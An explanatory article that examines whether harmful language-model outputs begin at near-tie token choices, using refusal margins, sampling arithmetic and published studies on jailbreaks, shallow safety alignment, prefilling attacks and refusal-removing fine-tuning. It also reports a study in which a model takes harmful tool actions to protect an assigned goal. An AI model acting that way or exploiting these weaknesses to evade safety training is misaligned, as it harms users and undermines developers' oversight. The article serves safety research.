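# Near-Tie Token Choices and Alignment Failures in Language Models

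## Near-tie token choices and the claim about alignment failures

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and a near-tie is a step where the top two scores are almost equal. According to the near-tie hypothesis, alignment failures, which are answers that are harmful, deceptive, or against the developer's policy, tend to begin at near-ties. On this account, the model writes one token when it could almost as easily have written another, and the rest of the answer follows from that token.

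Near-ties are appealing partly because they are easy to spot. But researchers use the word "margin" for several different measurements, and a close choice between two tokens is not necessarily a close choice between a safe answer and a harmful one.

### From a prompt to a token

The raw score that a model gives a candidate token is its logit. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives "all" a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For candidate i with logit zᵢ,

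pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which in a real model holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. T is a setting called the temperature. When T is 1, the four words get probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

The decoding method determines which token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so here it picks "all" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" on 44% of draws and "the" on a third of them. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the logits for the next position, so one choice can affect everything after it.

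Lowering the temperature makes sampling favor the most likely token more strongly, and raising it evens out the probabilities. At T = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at T = 0.1 to 95%. At T = 10 the four words are nearly level, between 23% and 27%. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as an instruction to decode greedily. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that if two tokens tie exactly for first place, sampling gives them equal probability however low the temperature goes, while greedy decoding breaks the tie by a fixed rule, typically by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary's numbering.

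Their tutorial also shows how a single token can affect more than the text. In an invented example, a customer-support agent (a model that can call software tools) chooses between looking up an order, with a logit of 2.5, and escalating the case, with a logit of 1.35. At T = 1, the probabilities of those options are 64% and 20%. Two runs on the same complaint can therefore call different tools, receive different information and reach different refund decisions.

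### Refusals and jailbreaks

Learning to predict web text does not teach a model to refuse requests, so developers train it to do so later. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training: predicting ordinary text, imitating good responses to instructions, and learning from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. In their example of such a pair, the question is how to embezzle money and the preferred answer is a refusal. Developers can also include refusals in the second stage. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes mixing ordinary prompts with harmful prompts whose target response is a refusal, and cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples but the model still answered safely on roughly 95% of harmful prompts. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, describe the training as raising the logits, or scores, of words like "Sorry" relative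 to words like "Certainly" at the first step of the answer.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers keep finding them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given jailbreak, but it isn't fully standardised. Li and Liu count a success only if the reply both complies and stays on topic, which excludes replies that start by agreeing but then provide nothing. However, their highest figures count a request as broken if any one of eight attack prompts works on it, which is much easier to achieve than success with a single prompt. The benchmark organisation MLCommons instead reports the rate of acceptable answers without an attack minus the rate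 under attack.

Current models still fail some of these tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some answers to the other 8.5% may still be harmless, so that figure is not quite an attack success rate. Resistance to jailbreaks also varies widely between developers' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and the highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest. A result about token scores in one model may well not hold for another.

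### Three quantities that come apart

The top-two margin is the highest logit at a step minus the second highest. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, whose subject is reproducible output rather than safety, write it as

g = ℓ₍₁₎ − ℓ₍₂₎

and flag a step when g falls below a threshold τ. Nature supplies no value for τ. In the textbook example the margin between "all" and "the" is 0.3, which makes the step a near-tie at a threshold of 0.5 and an ordinary step at a threshold of 0.25. Any claim about near-ties is incomplete until it comes with its threshold.

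Li and Liu calculate the refusal margin at the first step of the answer by subtracting the highest logit in their list of affirmative words from the highest logit in their list of refusal words, regardless of where those words rank overall. A positive margin favours refusing. Suppose "Sorry" and "No" are level at the top and "Certainly" is far below. The top-two margin is then close to zero, but the refusal margin is large because the near-tie is between two ways of refusing. The refusal margin can also be close to zero while the top-two margin is large, as when "Sorry" and "Certainly" are level but a neutral opening word scores far above both.

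Using the refusal margin also means assuming that an answer either refuses or complies, which is becoming less true. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. A model can earn that reward by giving general guidance and leaving out the dangerous detail. One of the paper's sample answers opens with "Sorry" and declines the specifics, then discusses safety standards at some length and offers to draft a checklist. A reader can infer little about the rest of such an answer from its first token.

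The outcome shift is about consequences. Take the text so far, c, and two candidate tokens a and b. Then

outcome shift = P(harmful ending | c, a) − P(harmful ending | c, b)

This number can't be read from a single set of logits, so a researcher has to estimate it by letting the model finish the answer many times from each candidate token and counting how often each outcome occurs. The idea comes from work on reasoning. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) uses the term "pivotal tokens" for tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct solution, and notes that they are often not mistakes in themselves but choices that make success less likely. A step with a large outcome shift is a fork, regardless of the margin between its top two tokens.

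A harmless example shows how these can occur separately. Someone asks a model whether a whale is a fish, and the model answers, "No, a whale is a mammal, and a very big one." The numbers below are invented.

| Word written | Runner-up | Top-two margin | Share of the top word, between the two | Chance of a wrong verdict, with the word written and with the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | "Yes" | 6.0 | 99.8% | 1% and 95% |
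| "big" | "large" | 0.1 | 52% | 1% and 1% |

The model gave "big" and "large" nearly equal probabilities, but choosing one over the other doesn't affect the answer. The choice between "No" and "Yes" determines the whole answer, and it wasn't a near-tie because the model gave one of them a much higher probability.

Both patterns turn up in real models. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that the tokens to which models often give low probability include many interchangeable words, such as "Okay" and "Alright", as well as others that express actual confusion. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) show the opposite pattern, a decisive token and a confident choice, in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 dilemmas in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The model first answered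 with a single letter, A or B, and then acted through a software tool. The researchers wrote each letter into the transcript themselves to see what followed. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful letter and about 3% of the time after the refusing letter. Changing that one token shifted the outcome by about 95 percentage points, and the shift hardly varied between dilemmas.

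The model's own probability of choosing the harmful letter was near zero in 62 dilemmas and near one in 135. So in 197 of 252 cases, almost four in five, the model faced a fork that was not a near-tie. The set-up favors finding such forks because it puts the whole decision into one letter and then tells the model to act. In free text, a decision may be spread over many words. The experiment shows that confident forks exist, but not how common they are in ordinary answers.

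A fourth measure, entropy, often stands in for the margin, and the two are easy to mix up. Entropy describes how widely the model spreads probability over all its candidates:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Two tokens at 50% each give a margin of zero and an entropy of 0.69 nats. A hundred tokens at 1% each also give a margin of zero, but an entropy of 4.6. If one token has 50% and five hundred others have 0.1% each, the entropy is 3.8, far above that of the two-token tie, even though the top token leads each of the others by 6.2 logits. High entropy therefore doesn't show that there is a tie, but very low entropy rules out an exact one, because an exact tie for first place requires an entropy of at least 0.69.

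### A weak form and a strong form

*Safety Instincts* (2025) gives one reason to suspect that near-ties matter. It found that entropy is low from the start and stays low when a model refuses, but is higher and more variable when the model gives a harmful answer. However, this finding describes whole answers, while the hypothesis is about where answers begin to go wrong. The hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger version.

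- Weak form: near-ties are over-represented among the steps where failures begin. In symbols, P(near-tie | a failure begins here) > P(near-tie).
- Strong form: most failures begin at near-ties, so that watching those steps would catch most failures. Here P(near-tie | a failure begins here) has to be well above one half, whatever the background rate.

The weak form of the claim can be true even if most failures begin at steps that are not near-ties. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of rounding noise, found a top-two margin of 0.25 or less at 8.1% of steps. If 24% of failures began at such steps, near-ties would be over-represented about threefold, which would satisfy the weak form, but a monitor that checked only near-ties would miss about three-quarters of failures.

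*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured a parallel in mathematical reasoning. The study had seven small models solve problems, ran 64 continuations from each position it tested, and marked as failure triggers the tokens where the chance of a correct answer dropped by more than sampling noise could explain. It separately counted near-certain steps, where the model wrote its top choice and entropy was below 0.0561, which means the top token had a probability above 99%, or a lead of more than 4.6 logits at temperature one. Near-certain steps made up 64–78% of all tokens, depending on the model, but only 9–48% of the failure triggers. They were safer than the average step in every model, as one would expect from the weak form of the claim.

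The evidence is weaker for the strong form of the claim. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the triggers came at near-certain steps, so monitoring near-ties would have missed them, and this share rose with model size in both the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The remaining triggers weren't all near-ties either, because this test counts a step as uncertain even when the top token has a 95% probability. The failures were wrong sums rather than harmful answers, and all seven models have eight billion parameters or fewer. Still, anyone who applies the strong form to safety failures needs to explain why those failures would behave differently.

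Both forms of the claim require a failure to begin somewhere in the answer, which may not always happen. Ko and colleagues found no triggers in 30 wrong solutions by the smallest Llama model, because its chance of success was under 5% throughout. A jailbreak prompt could likewise make a harmful answer almost certain before the first token, and the answer would then contain no fork that could coincide with a near-tie.

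The hypothesis is worth testing mainly because the measurement takes so little compute. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 GPU-hours to trace outcome shifts through 1,610 solutions. A top-two margin takes one subtraction on logits the model has already computed, and near-ties are a minority of steps, so a developer could run a slower check on just those. The check would have to be accurate, because at the 8.1% rate a thousand-token answer contains about 80 near-ties, and most are presumably choices between near-synonyms such as "big" and "large".

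Outsiders can sometimes measure the margin too. Some providers return the log-probabilities of the leading tokens, and the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the logits divided by the temperature, because the softmax sum cancels. Two returned tokens are enough for a top-two margin. A margin between particular tokens is harder to get, because those tokens may not be among the ones returned. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared the letters of a multiple-choice question using the top five candidates, and in 261 of 12,672 samples it could only put a bound on the margin because too few of the letters were among the five. The same problem would arise for a refusal margin whenever every compliance word falls outside the list. Many services return no log-probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) tested models on moral fables and could get the 20 likeliest tokens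 for GPT-4o from OpenAI's interface, but Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models it tested offered no usable log-probabilities.

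## What the arithmetic of sampling predicts by itself

Some links between near-ties and bad answers hold in any model that samples tokens from softmax probabilities, regardless of its safety training. Evidence for the near-tie hypothesis therefore has to go beyond what sampling alone predicts.

### One choice between two tokens

Suppose a model has only two candidates at some step, a safe token and an unsafe one, and the refusal margin is g. The softmax formula then shrinks to

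P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(g / T))

| Refusal margin g | Chance of the unsafe token at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 | Chance of at least one unsafe token in 1,000 draws at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 26.9% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.67% | 7.6% | 99.9% |
| 12.7 | 1 in 100 billion | 3 in a million | 0.17% | 0.3% |

The last row uses the median margin that Li and Liu measured for Llama-3.2-1B on 520 harmful requests. Greedy decoding would pick the safe token every time in the last three rows. At a margin of 5, sampling picks the unsafe token about once in 150 draws, so someone who sends the same request 1,000 times should expect about seven. The chance of at least one unsafe token in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance on a single draw.

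*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how repeated sampling affects a model's answers to 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers sampled per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

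For Llama-3.2-1B it rose from 16.6% to 99.5%, far more than the table would predict. At a margin of 12.7, the chance of at least one unsafe first token in 10,000 draws is about 3%. Part of the gap may come from the two-token simplification. If ten unsafe openings all had the same logit, their combined odds would be ten times as high, and the 3% would become 26%. The two studies also used different requests, and a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would, over 10,000 draws per request, flag at least one safe answer for 63% of requests. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many harmful answers open with a neutral word or turn harmful later.

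An average probability can also mislead. Suppose 1% of requests have a 67% chance of a harmful answer and the rest have none. The average is 0.67%, the same as if every request had a margin of 5, but 1,000 attempts at each request would produce harmful answers to only 1% of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that risk is often concentrated in the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they forecast from those instead of the average.

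### Failure without a near-tie

An answer can go wrong without a near-tie. If each of 500 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of producing an unsafe token, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With two candidates at temperature 1, a 0.1% chance corresponds to a logit margin of 6.9, so every one of these failures would begin at a step where the safe token was strongly favored.

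The margin at which failures begin depends on how many steps the risk is spread across. The next table holds the total risk at 39% and varies only the number of steps.

| Steps that share the risk | Chance of an unsafe turn at each | Two-token margin at each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 45 | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.4 |

Only the last row comes near a tie. The strong form of the hypothesis therefore holds only if risk is concentrated in very few steps and the token choices at those steps are near-ties.

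There are good reasons to expect some concentration. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, criticise a well-known argument that gives every token an independent 1% chance of error, which would leave a 100-token answer correct only 37% of the time. They propose two error rates, one for k key tokens and a much lower one for the other n − k:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

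Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. Nine percent of 500 is 45, the figure used in the second row of the table, and a margin of 4.5 is still not a near-tie. The estimate is a loose guide here because it concerns context, not safety. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

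A bad turn doesn't always ruin the answer either. Of the 358 maths solutions in which Ko and colleagues found at least one failure trigger, 32.4% still reached the right result. So the 39% is the chance of at least one unsafe turn, and the chance of a harmful ending could be lower.

### Why sampled failures look uncertain

Sampling sometimes writes a token that wasn't the model's top choice, and it does so most often where the margin is small. If such off-top tokens cause failures, the failures will cluster at near-ties even when near-ties have no special connection with safety. Suppose that only off-top tokens cause harm, and that each is equally likely to. Near-ties will then be over-represented among failures by a factor of

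P(off-top | near-tie) / P(off-top)

The size of this selection effect depends on the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, sorted 32,640 prediction steps of Qwen2.5-0.5B by top-two margin, and about 17% fell below 0.25. By the two-token formula at temperature 1, those steps would produce 30–33% of all the runner-up tokens, or 1.7 to 1.9 times their share of steps. The factor is larger for a more confident model. In Ko and colleagues' maths solutions, Qwen3-8B wrote a token other than its top choice at only about 3% of steps. At a very close two-way tie it would do so nearly half the time, so the factor for the closest ties would be about 16.

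In Ko and colleagues' maths data, unlucky draws explain part of the association between uncertain steps and failure, but not all of it. By their loose entropy test, uncertain steps were 1.7 to 3.6 times as common among failure triggers as among all tokens, depending on the model. Leaving off-top tokens out of both counts lowers that range to 1.5 to 3.3, and lowers the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B from 2.4 to 1.8.

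The unlucky draws did usually make failure more likely, though. Ko and colleagues took 17 trigger tokens in Qwen3-8B's solutions that were not the model's top choice and replaced each with the top choice. The chance of success rose in 15 cases.

Greedy decoding removes the selection effect because it always picks the most probable token. If failures under greedy decoding still begin unusually often at near-ties, random sampling can't be the reason. Filtering sampled answers, as in the calculation above, is a weaker control because the text before each trigger still contains sampled tokens.

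### How far a small disturbance can reach

Even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt, because hardware rounding errors can shift the logits slightly between runs. If no logit moves by more than e, the leading token's margin over any rival can shrink by at most 2e, since the leader can lose at most e and the rival can gain at most e. The top token can therefore change only at steps where the margin between the top two tokens is 2e or less, which is 0.1 or less when e = 0.05.

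The bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the shifts. As *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) proves, the distance from a positive margin to a tie is exactly half the margin: lower one token by that amount, raise the other by the same amount, and they are level. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a change of token. Some rival v must satisfy

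Δz(v) − Δz(top) > z(top) − z(v)

where z is a logit before the disturbance and Δz is how far it moved. Only relative movement matters, so raising every logit by 3 changes nothing. For the same reason, *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the margin with the range of the shifts, the largest minus the smallest, which is never more than 2e and may be much less.

Sampling responds more smoothly than greedy decoding to small shifts in logits. At temperature 1, shifts of up to 0.05 change the probability of any set of tokens by at most 2.5 percentage points, whereas under greedy decoding the same shifts can take a token from never chosen to always chosen. The 2.5-point limit follows from the two-token case in which *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* finds the largest possible effect.

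Chu and colleagues found 1.7 to 3.0 times as many candidates close to the top score at steps where a change in batch size altered the chosen token as at steps where it didn't. The bound implies that small disturbances must produce a pattern like this in any model, so the result isn't evidence about safety. The bound covers only a single step from identical text. Once the chosen token changes, the two runs continue from different text, and their later logits can differ by any amount.

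### Crossing from refusal to compliance

The 2e limit also applies to the refusal margin. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves it for the gap between a correct label and its best competitor, and the proof carries over to two lists of words because the best score in each list can move by at most e. A refusal margin of 12.7 can therefore fall to zero only if at least one logit moves by 6.35 or more. A different prompt can move a logit that far, but rounding won't, since the typical shift that Du and colleagues measured in TinyLlama was about 0.026.

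Suppose someone edits a prompt little by little until the model answers a request that it first refused. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, the refusal margin starts positive and ends negative, so it must cross zero. The margin moves in jumps because prompts change by whole tokens, but if no edit moves it by more than d, at least one version of the prompt has a margin within d/2 of zero.

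*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested a similar crossing for personas, using two ways to push a model toward one. The researchers put N examples in the prompt and added a vector of strength m to the model's internal activations. They modelled the log-odds of the persona as

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

with the other letters as fitted constants. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona should take over. These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the crossing points that the researchers observed.

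A strong jailbreak can push a model well past the point where refusal and compliance are equally likely. If a request has a refusal margin of 6 and a jailbreak lowers it by 12, the new margin is −6, and in the two-token case the model picks the compliant token 99.8% of the time. The harmful answer then begins with a high-confidence token choice. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) reported a similar pattern in image classifiers. It studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Their average distance to the nearest decision boundary was 0.37, compared with 0.27 for the unaltered images, so closeness to a boundary couldn't be used to detect them.

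The choice of prompts can therefore create or hide an association between failures and near-ties. *CRaFT* (2026) selects 100 harmful prompts for which the model gives substantial probability to both refusing and complying. This selection suits its purpose of tracing the two competing computations inside one prompt, but it means that any failures in the set would start close to a zero refusal margin. An attack that stops at its first success will also tend to collect borderline cases.

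### A fair test

A fair test compares harmful forks with other steps of the same kind. Its result is an enrichment ratio:

E = P(near-tie | harmful fork) / P(near-tie | matched step)

A value of 1 means that near-ties are no more common at harmful forks than elsewhere. The answers should come from greedy decoding, and researchers need to fix two thresholds in advance, one for the top-two margin and one for the outcome shift. They also have to insert the runner-up token themselves at confident steps. If they relied on sampling, a token with a 0.1% chance would appear in a set of 64 draws only 6% of the time, and the search would find forks mainly at near-ties.

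The matching should cover at least position, token type and how open-ended the content is. The opening words of an answer may be both less certain and more consequential than later ones. Some types of token also change more easily than others. Du and colleagues found that digits were over-represented eightfold among the tokens that changed with number format. Refusals follow a formula, while a story can continue in many ways, so a harmful story should be compared with a harmless story.

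The figures below are invented. They describe 10,000 steps, with 200 harmful forks among them.

| Kind of step | All steps | Near-ties among them | Harmful forks | Near-ties expected at forks | Near-ties found at forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 500 | 100 (20%) | 100 | 20 | 28 |
| Later content words | 3,500 | 420 (12%) | 80 | 9.6 | 12 |
| Later function words | 6,000 | 180 (3%) | 20 | 0.6 | 2 |
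| Total | 10,000 | 700 (7%) | 200 | 30.2 | 42 |

Near-ties make up 21% of the forks and 7% of all steps, so the unmatched ratio is 3.0. But half of the forks fall among the opening words, where near-ties are common anyway. After matching by kind of step, we would expect 30.2 near-ties among the 200 forks. There are 42, which lowers the ratio to about 1.4. That excess is only about 2.4 standard deviations, so 200 forks would barely be enough to detect it. The other 158 forks aren't near-ties, which would refute the strong form even if the weak form held.

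A ratio above 1 might still have little to do with safety. *Control the Temperature* (2025) found that, in maths solutions, the steps where sampling tended to spoil a correct answer also tended to have high entropy. In many tasks, the choices that affect the outcome may also be the uncertain ones, so researchers should also calculate the ratio for forks that lead to harmless mistakes. If that ratio is the same, the finding applies to forks in general and is not specific to safety.

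A high ratio also would not show that near-ties are the best place to intervene. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, worked with models that build a continuous representation of a text and convert it into tokens at the end. They replaced this last stage with a simpler one, then corrected half of the tokens in each text on which the two stages disagreed. Correcting rare words first improved the text's score under a separate language model more than correcting tokens at random, but correcting low-margin tokens first did worse than random.

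## Measurements of the refusal margin at the first token

Most refusals are recognisable from their first few words, so the start of an answer is the natural place to measure how close a model comes to complying. If the refusal margin there is usually small, many harmful answers could begin at near-ties, but if it is usually large, an unlucky draw at the first token will rarely turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

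### Safety training and the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training changes little beyond the opening of an answer. In its tests with 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then compared chat models with their base models, the versions that have only learned to predict text. Both versions read the same harmful answers, which a third model had written. At each position, the researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions for the next token:

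D = Σᵥ p_chat(v) · log [p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and D is zero where the two models' predictions are identical. D was far higher at the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next word much as the base model did.

Qi and colleagues also fixed the opening of the answer, which greatly changed how often the models gave harmful answers. When the base models had to continue from "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B, although neither model had safety training. When the chat models had to continue from the start of a harmful answer, the share rose from near zero to over 50% as the fixed part got longer.

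Further training that removes refusals also acts mainly on the first few tokens. In one experiment, six training steps raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed much more than its predictions for later ones.

The divergence shows where safety training acts, but measuring the refusal margin requires the logits, because a larger divergence can accompany a smaller margin. Suppose only two openings are possible. Training that raises the chance of refusing from 30% to 99% gives a divergence of 1.14 and leaves a refusal margin of 4.6. Training that raises it from 1% to 50% gives a larger divergence, 1.61, but leaves an exact tie.

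### The margin on 520 harmful requests

Li and Liu compared those logits for three small models on 520 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Their refusal margin is the highest refusal logit minus the highest affirmative one, taken from lists of 24 and 8 entries. The affirmative list includes "Certainly" and "Here", while the refusal list includes "Sorry" and "cannot" but also "However" and "Instead". They calculated the margin for each base model and its safety-trained version, using the same chat format for both.

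| Model | Median margin, base model | Median margin, safety-trained model | Mean change | Chance of complying at the trained median, two-token case at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | +5.0 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | +11.4 | 3 in a million |
| gemma-2-2b | +2.4 | +14.8 | +11.6 | 4 in ten million |

The margin widened on 97.5–99.8% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama and gemma, a typical refusal is far from a tie between refusing and complying.

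The smallest model, Qwen, comes much closer to a tie, with half of its margins at or below 1.5. Under greedy decoding, the first token was on the refusal list for at least 92.1% of requests in every model (98.8% in the best case), and the margin can't be negative when a refusal token comes first. At most 7.9% of Qwen's margins were therefore negative, so at least 42% of its requests had a margin between 0 and 1.5. Those are weak refusals, but only margins below a stated threshold, such as 0.25, count as near-ties.

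Even when the median margin is large, individual margins can also be much smaller, and some of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues got from Llama-3.2-1B under greedy decoding may have started from such margins.

Two of the base models already had positive medians, which is odd for models without safety training. Common words on the refusal list, such as "No" and "However", may partly explain this. A positive margin doesn't by itself show that a model refuses.

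The size of the margin also depends on the formula. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) adds up each list instead of taking its best entry:

G = log Σ exp(z_refusal) − log Σ exp(z_compliance)

At temperature 1, the new formula gives the log of the odds that the model opens with a word from the first list rather than the second. A sum of n terms is at most n times its largest term, so with Li and Liu's lists the new formula could raise a margin by up to log 24, or 3.2, and lower it by up to log 8, or 2.1. A change of that size matters little for a margin of 12.7 but could make a margin of 1.5 negative.

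*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses a third version, which compares the refusal words with every other token. The score is log [P / (1 − P)], where P is the total probability of the refusal words. Suppose the logits are 12 for "The", 10 for "Sorry" and 8 for "Certainly", with everything else negligible. Li and Liu's margin is then +2, which favours refusing, but the third score is about −2 because the answer will probably open with "The".

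Li and Liu themselves advise against comparing absolute margins between models with different tokenizers (the rules that split text into tokens), so the figures don't show that gemma refuses more firmly than Llama. Comparing the base and trained versions of one model is safer, and the margin changes greatly between them.

### Harmful text after the opening

If the opening works as a gate, the first token of a harmful answer should be improbable, and later tokens should be about as probable as those in ordinary text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, tested this with log-perplexity, which for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. They took harmful questions and answers from an existing training set and fed the answers, one token at a time, to two chat models and a base model.

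The log-perplexity of the harmful text was highest at the first token, dropped sharply at the next, and was below 2 after the second. With natural logarithms, a value of 2 corresponds to a probability of 13.5%. Safety training had lowered the text's probability mainly at the first token. From the second to the eighth token, the text was about as probable under Llama-3-8B-Instruct as under its base model, and at some positions more probable.

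This fits the idea of one early gate. It is weaker evidence that the steps after the gate are confident, because a token with a probability of 13.5% or a little more could easily be part of a near-tie. The tested models also didn't write these answers themselves, so some tokens may not have been their top choices.

Even so, the result limits where near-ties could matter. On a plain request, the first harmful token is usually improbable, so the first token choice isn't a near-tie between refusing and complying. After a few harmful tokens, the model may face many near-ties, but these could be ordinary ones between two ways of continuing the same answer. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless dialogues had similar perplexities in the base model, as we would expect if most of these later choices had nothing to do with safety.

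### Why training acts mainly on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to a lack of training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. People who write example answers don't write them that way. In later training, which rewards or penalises the model's own answers, a model that already opens with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening to penalise.

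Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a reason based on the mathematics of learning. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a model's tendency to continue in the direction that the text has already taken. In its strict form, for any small number ε there is a position t_c after which the base model predicts the next token of the answer almost with certainty:

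p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

Training changes a prediction less when the model already gives the target token a high probability. For a target token with probability p, the training loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − p). If the base model gives the opening word of a refusal a probability of 5%, the slope is −0.95, so training raises that word's logit. If "request" is already 99% likely after "I cannot fulfill your", the slope is only −0.01, so training raises its logit much less.

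Lyu and colleagues prove a general version for two common methods, imitating example answers and direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If the strict form holds, and if the training steps are few and small enough, the model's predictions late in the answer stay close to the base model's. Training on complete refusals would then still mainly change the opening.

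Real models only partly meet the assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in two base models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probabilities rose steeply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, by their estimate. The researchers call this a "soft" version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, which can be worded in many ways.

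At p = 0.5, though, the gradient on the logit is still half its maximum. The measurement is therefore evidence that training tends to concentrate on early tokens, but it doesn't show that training has no effect on later ones. An average of 0.5 also doesn't reveal the margins at individual tokens, since it could come from a mixture of near-certain tokens and uncertain ones.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different account, in which early tokens get strong gradients because they depend on short chains of earlier tokens, and the training signal decays at later positions. Late tokens to which the base model assigns low probability could distinguish the two accounts, because Lyu and colleagues' argument predicts a strong training signal on those tokens and the decay account predicts a weak one.

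*ShallowDefend* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It trained a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before replying, then repeated the divergence measurement. The divergence, which had been concentrated in the first few tokens, now spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Safety training can therefore act later in an answer if the decision comes later, which is a little easier to explain by predictability than by position alone.

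Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can open with a long refusal and still turn to harmful text partway through. Measuring the margin at the first token can't detect this, so the margins at later tokens need to be measured too.

### Reasoning models

A first-token margin works even less well for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, each with an ordinary chat model of the same lineage. For two of the reasoning models, most sampled responses to harmful requests began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused.

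In one example, the final layer gave "Okay" a probability of 55%, "Alright" 45%, and "I" close to zero. If those figures describe a single step, the top-two margin is about 0.2, which is a near-tie at a threshold of 0.25. But the two tied openings are interchangeable. The refusal margin is far below zero, and would be whether the answer ended in a refusal or in harmful instructions.

Yang and colleagues therefore looked at internal activations. Their method needed a first token that separates refusing from complying, so they ran it on the ordinary chat models. They took up to 50 harmful prompts, wrote a harmless version of each with as few changes as possible, and traced which connections in the network contributed to the logit difference between "Sure" and "I". They used these results to select 200 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another. They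 then derived a refusal direction at each layer from the effect of switching those heads off. Shifting one reasoning model's activations along these directions cut its share of harmful answers from 45% to 21%, so the directions appear to carry over from the chat models.

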